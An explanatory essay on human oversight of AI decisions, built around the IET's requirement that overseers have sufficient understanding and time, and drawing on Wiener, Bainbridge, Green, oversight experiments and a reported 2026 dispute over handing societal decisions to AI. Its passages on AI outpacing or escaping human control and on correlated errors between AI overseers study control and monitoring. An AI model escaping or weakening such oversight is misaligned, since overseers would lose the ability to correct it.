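# Human control of AI decisions: sufficient understanding and sufficient time to intervene

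## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene when its outputs or actions create a risk. A person who does this is an overseer. An overseer overrides the AI by rejecting, correcting or stopping something it has proposed or begun. Almost all guidance on AI calls for human oversight, often with little detail about what an overseer needs in order to do the job.

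The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers in London, went a little further in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). One of the publication's ethical principles keeps important decisions under human oversight, with the condition that people should not commit themselves to a decision until they have "sufficient understanding of potential impacts and sufficient time to prevent unintended consequences".

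The idea appears twice more in the same chapter. In the conclusions, the engineers warn about machine learning, which builds software by having it extract patterns from data. They write that because of how it works, people may be unable to follow a machine's decisions in time to prevent unintended consequences. According to the closing checklist, designers should consider how the system allows for human oversight, and how people can grasp the impacts of a proposed decision "in the time available to prevent unsafe consequences".

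The checklist words the requirement differently from the principle. The principle requires the designer to secure enough time, while the checklist treats the time as fixed and requires the understanding to be reached within it. The checklist also replaces "unintended" with "unsafe", which is narrower, since a wrongly refused loan is unintended but doesn't hurt anyone. It refers to decisions that an AI system "proposes", which leaves out systems that act without waiting for a person. These differences may not be deliberate, but an engineer who works from the checklist alone could meet it and miss part of the principle.

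The publication has modest authority. Volunteers from industry and government wrote it for senior managers who are not specialists, with funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government research body. *Safe use of AI on the edge*, by Lenton, quotes Alec Banks, a Dstl scientist who contributed to the publication and did not regard it as a formal rule book. The IET cautions that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law, which in the European Union now includes an AI Act that has its own requirement for human oversight. Safety specialists do take notice of the publication, though. A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists it among current industry and government reports on AI.

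### Where the clause on time and understanding came from

The principle is one of eight themes. The others are privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, individual and corporate responsibility, and the promotion of human values. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other organisations. It found the same eight themes, in the same order and with nearly the same definitions, but used the label "professional responsibility" where the engineers have "individual and corporate responsibility".

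Fjeld and colleagues define "human control of technology" only as a requirement that important decisions remain subject to human review. The engineers changed "review" to "oversight" and added the condition about understanding and time, which seems to be their own. An earlier flyer from the same institution, IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* (2022), already names human control of technology as a concern, but without the condition. The condition also does not seem to come from *A Survey on Ethical Principles of AI and Implementations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which the engineers do cite. That survey lists eleven principles on which guidelines converge, from transparency to solidarity, and human control is not one of them. (The nearest is "freedom and autonomy".) The 2024 reference list omits the Harvard survey by Fjeld and colleagues, so the only evidence that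 the engineers borrowed from it is the very close match between the texts.

The drafters don't say why engineers would want the extra clause, but a plausible reason is that "review", the word they replaced, can mean a review after the decision. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software can appeal a month later and still get the money. Safety engineers mostly deal with harm that an appeal can't undo, so for them a person's involvement is worth little unless it comes early enough to prevent the harm and the person knows what is at stake.

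### The engineering terms

A safety-related system, such as a car's anti-lock brakes, is one whose failure could injure people or damage property or the environment. The IET also counts some systems that only give advice, such as software that helps manage ambulances.

IEC 61508, the basic international standard in the field, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. An airbag depends on functional safety because it protects a passenger only if a sensor detects the crash, the control unit responds and the bag inflates in time, whereas a padded dashboard protects just by being soft.

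The IET adopts the international definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A pan of hot oil on a stove is a hazard even if it burns nobody. Risk, by contrast, combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

A safe state is a condition in which the hazard is under control. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car stopping at the side of the road. The car may need a few tens of seconds to do this, while a ship may need several days to reach port and has to keep operating safely throughout. A machine that can reach a safe state quickly and unaided depends much less on how fast a person can intervene.

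AI that advises leaves the action to a person, as a navigation app does when it suggests a turn. AI that acts goes ahead unless a person stops it, as automatic emergency braking does. What happens if the overseer does nothing is therefore different. With the navigation app, a slow driver misses a turn. With the brakes, a slow driver has in effect agreed. (Advice can have deadlines too: a dispatcher who ponders a recommendation for ten minutes has delayed an ambulance.)

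People also describe oversight by the overseer's place relative to the "loop" in which a system senses, decides and acts. A pharmacist who must approve every prescription that a program suggests is in the loop. A driver who watches while the car keeps itself in lane, ready to take the wheel, is on the loop. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives a car's fuel injection as an example of a process that leaves people out of the loop, because it runs too fast for anyone to supervise as it happens. The paper adds a person "after the loop", who looks at what the system has already done. A bank employee who reverses a fraudulent payment the next day is after the loop.

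These labels depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a quality inspector at the end who rejects faulty items. The inspector is an outside check if the system is only the machinery, but a person in the loop if it is the whole factory floor. Applying a label also doesn't mean that the person can do anything useful. Some organisations have a person approve automated decisions that are in practice already made, which Manheim and Homewood say gives the process only "a veneer of human oversight".

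### Oversight and control

The theme's title uses the term "human control", while its text uses "human oversight". Many writers treat the two as synonyms. Manheim and Homewood reviewed how people use the terms in management and in AI, and propose distinguishing them. They describe control as operational. It happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, for instance through a programmed speed limit or a person who can shut the machine down. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of management and policy, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage and give people reasons to do better next time.

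The line between oversight and control is not perfectly clean, since the paper also recognises "active" oversight, in which a person monitors a running system and steps in. But its conclusion that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control holds however one classifies the cases. A night guard who watches a fire on a screen but has no telephone is overseeing the building, in a sense, but is not preventing any damage. The engineers want human oversight that leaves time to prevent consequences, which requires both a person watching and a working means of intervening.

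This terminology is a proposal based on a literature review, and others divide the subject differently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably reach them. That requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with obstacles. On this view, power over the machine is only a means to those goals. A nurse who can switch off a faulty ventilator has control of the ventilator, but needs another way to supply air to achieve the goal of keeping the patient breathing.

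The broader definition is too general to tell an engineer what to put on a control panel. But it does correct a habit of ignoring what happens after someone presses the stop button. Stopping the AI can have its own impacts, and an overseer has to understand those too.

### Three questions inside one sentence

The requirement leaves three things undefined: which decisions are important, what the overseer must understand, and how much time is enough.

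The IET does not say how to decide which decisions are important, but its examples make severity the obvious guide. It accepts that the benefits of AI may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision when a machine works behind a physical guard and can hurt nobody. It is far more cautious where the consequences could be severe. It also suggests that an AI assistant that approves routine work might not be allowed to approve safety-related work without human oversight.

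AI can affect safety without making anything that looks like a decision, so looking at severity alone will not find every case. The IET gives the example of a sensor network that uses AI to recognise patterns. If the network fails, it may feed bad information to a conventional safety device. An AI controller might also run a process in a way that makes the emergency protection respond more often, and every extra demand is another chance for the protection to fail. A team that lists only the moments when somebody has to click "approve" will therefore probably miss some important decisions. Engineers address this with hazard analysis, in which the team takes each function of the system and asks what would happen if it delivered too much, too little, too late, or the opposite of what it should.

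The principle requires the overseer to understand "potential impacts", meaning what will happen. The warning about machine learning instead concerns whether people can understand the machine's decisions. A plant operator may know exactly what will happen if a valve closes and have no idea why the AI decided to close it. The IET gives mixed guidance on how much of the "why" is necessary. It says warnings should demand minimal understanding of how the AI processes data, but also that the supervisor should have a comprehensible mental model of how the machine operates. These can be reconciled, since a driver knows what brakes do without knowing their chemistry, but the publication does not specify how detailed the supervisor's understanding must be.

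Manheim and Homewood set a stricter requirement. They argue that an overseer generally needs to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how the parts interact, and how the whole system responds to different kinds of change. They accept that instruments can provide some of this understanding, as a speedometer does for a driver who would otherwise have to guess the car's speed. John McDermid, writing for the University of York, lists knowledge, time and skill as the conditions for any override.

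The IET gives no figure for sufficient time, and no single figure could be right for both a braking car and a ship heading for port. Instead, it says that for every failure the designers foresee, there should be a human response that brings the system to a safe state soon enough to avoid an accident. Time is therefore sufficient when the time available is longer than the time required. The time available runs from the start of a deviation until harm can no longer be prevented. The time required is what a person needs to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act, plus the time the action needs to take effect. The requirement doesn't cover failures that the designers did not foresee, since nobody will have rehearsed a response to them.

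The two halves of the requirement have to be settled together, because the time a person needs to intervene includes the time needed to understand the decision. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, rewrites part of the software that runs a hospital's drug cabinets. The new version goes live in ten minutes unless an engineer rejects it. Rejecting it takes a second and reading the changed lines takes five minutes, but working out how the change affects the rest of the program takes an hour. The engineer therefore has to guess whether to approve or reject it. Rejecting it could also be a mistake, because the change may repair a fault that is already giving patients wrong doses.

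The hospital could hold the release until the next morning, if the old fault can wait that long. It could also confine the agent to small changes in parts of the program that the engineer knows well, so that ten minutes is enough. Neither option would work for some software. Manheim and Homewood point out that even the people who actively develop a complex system very often do not understand what a change to its code will cause. They do not consider real-time human oversight of such changes meaningful, and note that developers can instead run automated tests or obtain formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs about what the code will do. The hospital's engineer would then have to decide beforehand, without the ten-minute limit, which tests or proofs to require for a change.

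## Arguments for and against keeping important decisions under human oversight

The worry that people will understand a machine only when it is too late is much older than today's AI. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave an early and still very clear statement of it. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The argument runs roughly as follows:

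1. People can stop a machine from doing harm only if they understand what it is doing before the harm is complete.
2. Machines work much faster than people, who may not understand how a machine performed a task until long after it has finished.
3. People may therefore fail to stop the harm even though they are able to switch the machine off.

Wiener explained the third step by comparing an operator who has an off switch but no timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his legs. Even a machine that is slow by a computer's standards can cause this problem. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that runs at maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

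The evidence for the second step included a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Because the program had developed the improved strategy itself, nobody had understood it in advance.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. He argued that a machine "is not a genie" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). In his view, a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer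 for human failings.

Samuel's point about the will barely weakens Wiener's argument, because the bottle factory has no will either. It does what its owner specified, and the owner finds out too late that the specification was wrong. Samuel's own program also counts against the claim that a machine's output contains only what people put in. Samuel supplied the rule for learning from past games, but not the resulting strategy. Today's AI developers are in much the same position, since they choose the data and the training method and then have to test the model to find out what it does.

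Wiener argued that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot get "the data to intervene" in time, they had better be sure they have given it the right purpose. He did not conclude that a person must watch every machine. A designer can therefore either slow the machine down until people can follow it or decide beforehand what it may do. Safety engineers do both, and much of the disagreement about human oversight concerns which approach suits which decision.

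### A second check when the harm is permanent

The argument from error correction is that all people and machines make mistakes, and a second check catches some of them. The check can come later if the harm is reversible. An amputation is permanent, so checking that decision is useful only beforehand. On this argument, a person should check decisions with permanent consequences before they take effect.

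A human check works only if the checker makes different mistakes from the machine. Suppose an AI system calculates a chemotherapy dose from the patient's weight, and a nurse has typed 86 kilograms into the record instead of 68. A pharmacist who repeats the calculation from the same record will get the same wrong dose. A pharmacist who has seen the patient might notice the error because they have independent information, which is knowledge about the situation from a source other than the AI.

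The premises also don't require a human checker. A second program could check decisions without getting tired, and a simple rule that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum may be better than either a person or an AI. People are useful as checkers mainly because they know things that aren't in the data and tend to make different mistakes from software. Two AI models trained on similar data might well make the same mistake. How often a human check helps has to be measured.

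The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect that human oversight would often fail. She observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. Those parts are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where hardly anything happens. People also get worse at taking over, because skills fade without practice. They can't take over instantly either, because they need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they took over, to get a feel for the process.

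Her most damaging point is that if a computer is installed because it decides faster and better than a person, using more information, then a person can't check its decisions as it makes them. At most, the person can judge whether they look acceptable. More reliable automation also gives its overseer less practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

Instead of removing the operator, Bainbridge suggested alarms, a period of manual control in every shift, and simulator practice where manual control is impractical. These remedies cost money, and somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Her objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument from error correction, but it shows that a useful human check is much more expensive than it looks. An organisation that appoints an overseer without paying for these remedies shouldn't expect the overseer to correct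 many errors, and experiments in which people miss AI errors are further reason for doubt.

In emergencies, there is a case for keeping people out of the decision altogether, because waiting for them can itself cause permanent harm. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres every second, so if automatic emergency braking had to wait a second and a half for the driver's approval, the car would travel about another 21 metres before the brakes came on. If the system also has a better record than human drivers, a driver who overrides it will on average make things worse. The risk of permanent harm is then a reason to let the machine act without waiting for a check, rather than a reason to require one.

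This objection is correct for brakes and airbags, and nobody proposes that they wait for the driver's approval. The usual reply is that people still make the important decision, but earlier, when engineers choose the conditions in which the brakes may act and test them in those conditions. That reply is good as far as the testing goes, but engineers can learn little from a good average record about a situation the designers never considered, and in some accidents people had to overrule a machine that was acting on false information. Many emergencies also last much longer than a second, and a controller who has 20 minutes to decide whether to shut down a chemical plant has time to check a second instrument.

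### Who answers for the outcome

People also want human oversight so that somebody is responsible when things go wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning cannot always foresee or control what it does.
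3. Such a machine can therefore do harm for which it is not fair to hold anybody responsible.

Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that the usual ideas about responsibility could not close. Advocates of oversight hope to close this gap by having a person who knows what the machine is doing and can stop it.

The first premise is too strong. The owner of a bad-tempered dog can't foresee which child it will bite, but is still to blame for taking it to a playground. A company that releases an unpredictable machine is in a similar position, and the law can require the company to pay compensation even without proof of fault. This narrows the gap considerably but doesn't quite close it, because a company can pay compensation even if nobody judged the risk acceptable before the accident.

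In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for sufficient human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A delivery drone that avoids a crowded playground, even though the shortest route crosses it, meets this condition in that respect. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the design or use to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

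Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to operate the system directly. A well-designed airbag can meet both, although nobody controls it during the crash. A clerk who approves an AI's recommendations without knowing how it goes wrong does not help meet either one. The tracking condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict, as a passenger's and a pedestrian's may. The tracing condition is more directly useful to an engineer because it requires the person who answers for the system to understand it.

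In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that the nearest human operator often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She called this a moral crumple zone because the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If she is right, appointing an overseer can be worse than leaving a responsibility gap, which at least gives people a reason to keep looking for the cause.

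The natural reply is to make blame depend on control. An overseer who lacked the information, time or means to intervene isn't responsible for failing to do so, though the people who designed the job may be. The IET's condition that overseers have sufficient understanding and time would then protect them as well as the public. This principle is ethically sound, but a company under investigation has a strong incentive to ignore it, and overseers may also blame themselves.

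Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible overseers feel when software narrows their choices. In their online experiment, 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten simulated flights of 40 seconds each. In each flight, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available, depending on the group, and greyed out any others as unsafe. In the first nine flights, the right action was always available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash before answering a questionnaire about responsibility.

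Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had known less and had less influence on the outcome. Between two, four and six options there was no significant difference, so a small amount of choice was enough to sustain the feeling. (The paper is inconsistent about whether participants' views of the AI's own responsibility changed. Its abstract reports no change, while its results include a significant difference between one option and six.)

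The single-option group also decided faster and more accurately, which seems to support the objection about emergencies. But the study's design ensured that the remaining option was correct, whereas a real AI system sometimes leaves the wrong one. Participants might not have caught such an error, since they rejected all the available options in fewer than 2% of decisions. People with two options did no better than people with six, even though the simulated AI had already removed four bad options.

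The last flight bears on Elish's warning. No action could have saved that drone, so the people with several options had no more control over the crash than the people with one. Those with several options still reported feeling more responsible, though the earlier flights, when their choices affected the outcome, may have influenced their answers. An employer might therefore get overseers to accept blame by offering them a choice that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices" and think offering them should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. The experiment was a simulation without real consequences, and most participants probably had little experience with drones, so professional overseers may react differently.

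### Judgement and legitimacy

Some arguments for leaving important decisions to people apply even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that computers should never make important decisions, because they will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. An experienced judge, for instance, can see that applying a rule would be cruel in a particular case and look for a way around it. The weak point of the argument is its prediction that computers will always lack these qualities. Human officials can also be hurried, prejudiced or cruel, so a fair comparison is between computers and the people who would actually make the decisions.

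An argument from legitimacy avoids this problem. It holds that power over people is legitimate only if they can demand reasons from whoever holds it and ultimately replace that person, and that nobody can hold a machine to account in this way. People who answer to the public should therefore keep the final say, however accurate the machine is. Similarly, most people would object to a dictatorship even if a wise dictator might choose better policies than a parliament. The argument is strong for courts, police and welfare offices but hardly applies to an airbag. Anyone who accepts it must also be willing to accept some worse decisions.

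Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, shares the concern about legitimacy but thinks that human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that, on the evidence, people cannot do what the policies require. The policies therefore give little protection, but they make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use. For example, a welfare office might buy an unreliable fraud detector that it should have rejected, because it can defend the purchase by saying that an official will sign off every case.

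More training for the official would be a weak reply to Green, because his objection is partly about who bears the burden of proof. He proposed that an agency should first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could go ahead. People would still control the machine, but through an institution and in advance. This process suits a benefits system, which can wait for approval. It would not help an operator respond to a fault in a running plant, although it could establish beforehand whether the operator's job is possible.

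The IET's condition partly answers Green's objection, since an official with 30 seconds for each case lacks sufficient time. But somebody has to measure how much time officials have and be prepared to reject the system if it is too little. A policy that only repeated the words "sufficient time" would be open to the same criticism as the 41 policies Green reviewed.

### The public dispute of November 2026

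In November 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. Ball said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). On 18 November Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as a personal view. A week earlier, Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) had quoted a developer at a big AI laboratory who did not want people to live under the rule of an AI but saw no other option, and preferred it to everyone dying.

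*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) describes a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on keeping control. They cite self-driving cars, arguing that if the cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive far less.

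The comparison works for cars because the passenger still picks the destination, everyone agrees that a crash is bad, and there are millions of trips to count. A government has to decide which goals to pursue, and nobody can run the same country many times to compare the results. Good safety statistics could therefore justify letting AI drive cars but not letting it govern.

Rival executives rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said earlier that month that losing all agency and control over the future in return for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Both men were talking about society as a whole. Altman came closer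 to the engineers' concern at the United Nations in September, when he warned that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the Axios report the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Axios stood by its report. Amodei made the argument from legitimacy, writing that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which efficiency does not justify giving up self-government.

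Amodei thinks AI should not govern, but he described his view as mixed on AI completing tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as finding more autonomy for AI "clearly desirable in many cases". According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he also named limits he might accept, including limits on using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems, and slowing or stopping some deployments so that people have time to adapt to job losses.

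The distinction is useful, but it leaves out much of what concerns safety engineers. Running a chemical plant or dispatching ambulances is a task, not a form of government, yet a mistake can kill people. In a February newspaper interview, Amodei said people would really want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Those are the cases for which the IET most wants human oversight. (Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.) The Straits Times points out that his November reply did not address the February remark. The two positions would be compatible if AI took over a safety-critical task only after extensive testing and people kept a working way to stop it.

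Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Anthropic says that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. But it also says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Employees can oversee that work as it happens only if they understand the changes about as fast as Claude makes them, a difficulty that Wiener described in 1960.

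The denial did not convince everyone. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the leaders who reject a handover have no better plan. Not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handover. Bainbridge's objection supports this concern, because if AI becomes better than people at nearly every decision, those who formally have the final say may be unable to judge what they approve.

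On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Burnham wants it to cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. It would also require that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

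That last guardrail covers both parts of the engineers' requirement, because people need understanding to recognize a problem and time to step in. It does not specify how quickly people must be able to do either. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

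## What an overseer needs to understand, and when oversight improves a decision

Suppose an AI system examines a stroke patient's brain scan, finds no bleeding, and recommends a drug that dissolves blood clots. A doctor has a few minutes to accept or override the recommendation. There are four things the doctor might need to understand:

- how the AI works, such as which features of a scan it responds to
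- how reliable it is in this case, when the patient moved and the scan is blurred
- what the drug will do, which is to restore blood flow if the AI is right and possibly kill the patient if it missed a bleed
- what an override will do, since brain tissue keeps dying while the doctor waits for another scan

The IET asks for sufficient understanding of "potential impacts". That plainly covers the effects of giving the drug, and it should also cover the effects of withholding it, because either can harm the patient. To weigh these impacts, the doctor needs some idea of how likely each is, and that depends on the AI's reliability, which is not itself an impact. The drug is probably the right choice if the AI misses one bleed in ten thousand, but probably not if it misses one in three on blurred scans. An overseer therefore needs to understand the effects of the action, the effects of overriding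 it, and the AI's reliability in the case at hand.

Knowing how an AI works helps an overseer mainly to judge how reliable it is. A doctor who knows that it learned only from scans of adults has good reason to distrust it on a child, without knowing anything else about its design. Knowing the design helps more in situations too new for anyone to have a record of how the AI performs. Somebody should understand a system's components and how they interact, as Manheim and Homewood want overseers to, but it needn't be the doctor. Overseers in different roles need different knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers, in which a radiologist corrects a single report in real time, developers watch for a decline across many patients and retrain the model, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts.

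Overseers do ask how the AI works. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Participants wanted insight into the AI's capabilities and how it reached its decisions. They were happier with approaches such as using knowledge of where the AI was reliable and unreliable to find points it had wrongly awarded.

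An explanation won't necessarily help an overseer who wants one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-study suggesting that explanations don't significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. The AI's forecasts of what will happen may not help either. In the preliminary results of *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw the AI's predicted outcomes tended to follow its recommendations more often, whether these were right or wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed.

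### Knowledge from outside the AI

In the University of York article, John McDermid explains that people need enough time to understand what an AI system recommends or is about to do before they can override it. They also need to know about the system's limitations, the consequences of actions, ethical problems such as bias, and the surroundings, because an action that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. Finally, they need the skill to carry out the override.

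McDermid adds that overseers should be able to get the knowledge independently of the AI, through training or separate sources. His example is a judge who receives a recommended prison sentence and can consult case law. He warns that if the system itself is the only source, control may be "illusory" and the person may simply click "OK". The less independent information the overseer has, the more the designers have to prove about the system beforehand.

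Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the AI misses 10% of bleeds and the doctor, working alone, misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same bleed in only 2% of cases. If they have trouble with the same blurred scans, they could both miss as many as 10%, and the doctor would catch none of the AI's misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies these bounds to pairs of AI overseers. When two checkers agree, you can't tell from that alone whether both are right or both have made the same mistake.

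In that study, reading the models' internal signals instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims accepted by both overseers from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from greater accuracy, but the errors were at least as correlated as before.

Some evidence from real work suggests that independent information helps people catch software errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers who screened child welfare reports using a risk score that the software sometimes miscalculated. The workers also drew on other information, and they were more likely to override the score when it was badly wrong.

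Independence is also a matter of degree. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of presenting an AI fact-checker's work on claims the AI was not confident about. Showing people the evidence it had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right and did not measurably lower it when the verdict was wrong. But the AI had chosen the evidence, so people could still miss a fact that it had failed to find.

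### What else an overseer needs

A knowledgeable person with plenty of time may still be a useless overseer, for instance because they are exhausted or don't care. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, therefore propose four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to be effective:

- Causal power is the power to make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. A stop button that doesn't work provides none.
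- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. The overseer must know that there is a risk and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack it, and so may someone whose mind wanders because the job is unbearably dull.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. A racist who oversees university admissions could use the power to override to make the outcome less fair.

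Epistemic access includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, the possible risks and benefits, how the overseer can intervene, and what each intervention would cause. This supports a modest view of how much an overseer must know. Sterz and colleagues treat explanations of the AI as one possible aid, and say that an overseer doesn't need to know everything, as long as they know enough to achieve their aims.

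They also argue that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. The reply to Elish made blame depend on information, time and means, but not on self-control.

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as a threat to the other conditions, not as a separate condition. An overseer with a few seconds' warning may not have time to understand a problem, and if the option to override disappears in a split second, the overseer has no causal power either. This is logically tidy, but McDermid's separate criterion for time is more useful to engineers, because they can measure time much more easily than epistemic access.

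Sterz and colleagues use the word "sufficient" in two of their definitions and leave it vague on purpose, because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory nearly circular, since an overseer is effective if they know enough to be effective. The conditions help explain why oversight fails, but somebody has to look at the results to find out whether it fails. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) accordingly describes effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly requires a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

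### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by its results, namely whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as a radiologist does when the software can't process a scan. In error detection, the AI gives no sign of a problem, so the overseer has to notice that its output is bad and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the overseer overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone reliably enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

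The order makes sense as a ranking of how much judgement each level requires, since an overseer doesn't have to detect a failure that the system announces. It is less useful as a guide to how much time the overseer has. A driver may have only seconds to take over, while a radiologist may have an hour to find an error.

Preventing unintended consequences clearly calls for handover and error detection. It also calls for synergy, because an overseer who catches many errors can still do harm by overriding good outputs. Gaube and colleagues include the risks introduced by human intervention among those that oversight has to reduce, and simple algebra is enough to work out when they outweigh the benefits.

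### When overrides raise accuracy

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows bleeding. Let a be the probability that the AI is right. The overseer corrects a share d of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs. The final answer is right in two situations. Either the AI is right and the overseer leaves it alone, which has probability a(1 − f), or the AI is wrong and the overseer corrects it, which has probability (1 − a)d. Together they give:

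joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

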